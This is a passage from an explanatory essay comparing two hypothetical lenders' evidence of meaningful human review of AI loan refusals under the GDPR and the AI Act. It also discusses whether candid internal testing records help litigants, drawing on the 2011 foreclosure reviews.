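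Birch has a four-page procedure and trained its reviewers in one afternoon. Its records list the documents each reviewer opened and include a sentence explaining each decision. Of the 59 records in an examiner's sample, 58 were adequate and one lacked a reason. Reviewers override about 39 refusals a week. In a test with 40 planted errors, they caught 31, or 77.5%. Birch has not written down who may stop the model.

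Alder's review may be well designed, if reviewers have the time and documents the policy describes. But the examiner has almost no evidence that they carry it out as designed. All 59 records she draws are signed, but none contains a reason or shows what the reviewer read. She can't conclude from this that the reviewers were careless. But the GDPR requires Alder to demonstrate compliance, and the Amsterdam appeal court did not accept Uber's description of its procedure as proof of meaningful review.

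Alder may still be able to strengthen its case with data it collected for other purposes. If its document archive logged every file that staff opened, the examiner could compare those logs with the approvals. She could also interview the reviewers separately and re-decide a sample of applications. If the logs show that reviewers opened the payslips in only 6 of 59 cases, Alder's policy will further weaken its case, because it required them to open the payslips in every case.

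Birch has much better evidence that people review its refusals and can change them, but it cannot claim from this sample that fewer than 5% of its records are inadequate. If 50 of its 1,000 weekly refusals are unsound and the test was realistic, reviewers miss about 11 of those every week, and those applicants don't get loans they should have had. A court might well find the reviewers' involvement meaningful despite these misses.

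Birch's file is weaker under the other rules. If the AI Act covers its model, Birch will have to show from December 2027 that somebody competent can stop the model, which it cannot show at present. Neither lender's file contains evidence that independent experts have challenged its model, so neither file would demonstrate effective challenge if the lender's group were subject to US supervision.

An examiner should prefer Birch's file to Alder's. Within weeks, Birch can test the stop function and name the people who may stop the model. Alder can keep better records from now on, but it can't create them for the 52,000 people it refused last year.

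### When honest records help the other side

Birch's lawyers might worry about its file because it contains a test in which reviewers missed nine of 40 errors. A rejected applicant could use that result to argue that the reviewers also missed an error in her application. Alder has no such document because it never ran a test.

In their 2011 review, the Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS based their conclusions about affidavit signing mainly on interviews with staff and on the servicers' own assessments of their foreclosure processes. A servicer that described its faults honestly therefore helped regulators build a case against it. If banks expect the same treatment, some will stop testing their reviewers or will test them only with errors that anyone would spot.

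But missing records also count against a bank. The regulators treated the lack of a clear audit trail as a fault in itself. When Bank of America supplied incomplete information, HUD OIG obtained sworn testimony with the Justice Department's help. One former employee described signing stacks of documents 12 to 18 inches high without reviewing them. HUD OIG also publicly reported that Ally had produced only 96 of the 113 files it requested. A bank without records therefore loses its best defence, and its employees may still have to testify.

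Some lawyers would suggest running the tests under legal privilege, which can keep certain communications with lawyers out of court, but the rules differ between countries. A bank that refuses to disclose a test will also find it hard to rely on a good result from it, and reviewers can't learn from errors that only the legal department is allowed to see.

Birch would do better to record what it did about the missed errors. Suppose six of the nine errors involved bonuses that the model had left out. Birch could add its rule on bonuses to the screen, test the reviewers again with new cases, and reopen recent refusals of applicants whose payslips show a bonus. An applicant could still use the first result against Birch, and some of the reopened cases might lead to claims for compensation. But under Article 83 of the GDPR, an authority setting a fine must take into account what the organisation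 did to reduce the damage, how far it cooperated, and whether it reported the infringement itself.

The most damaging record shows that the bank knew about an error and did nothing. If Birch files its test result and leaves the screen unchanged for two years, that record will mostly help the applicants who sue the bank.
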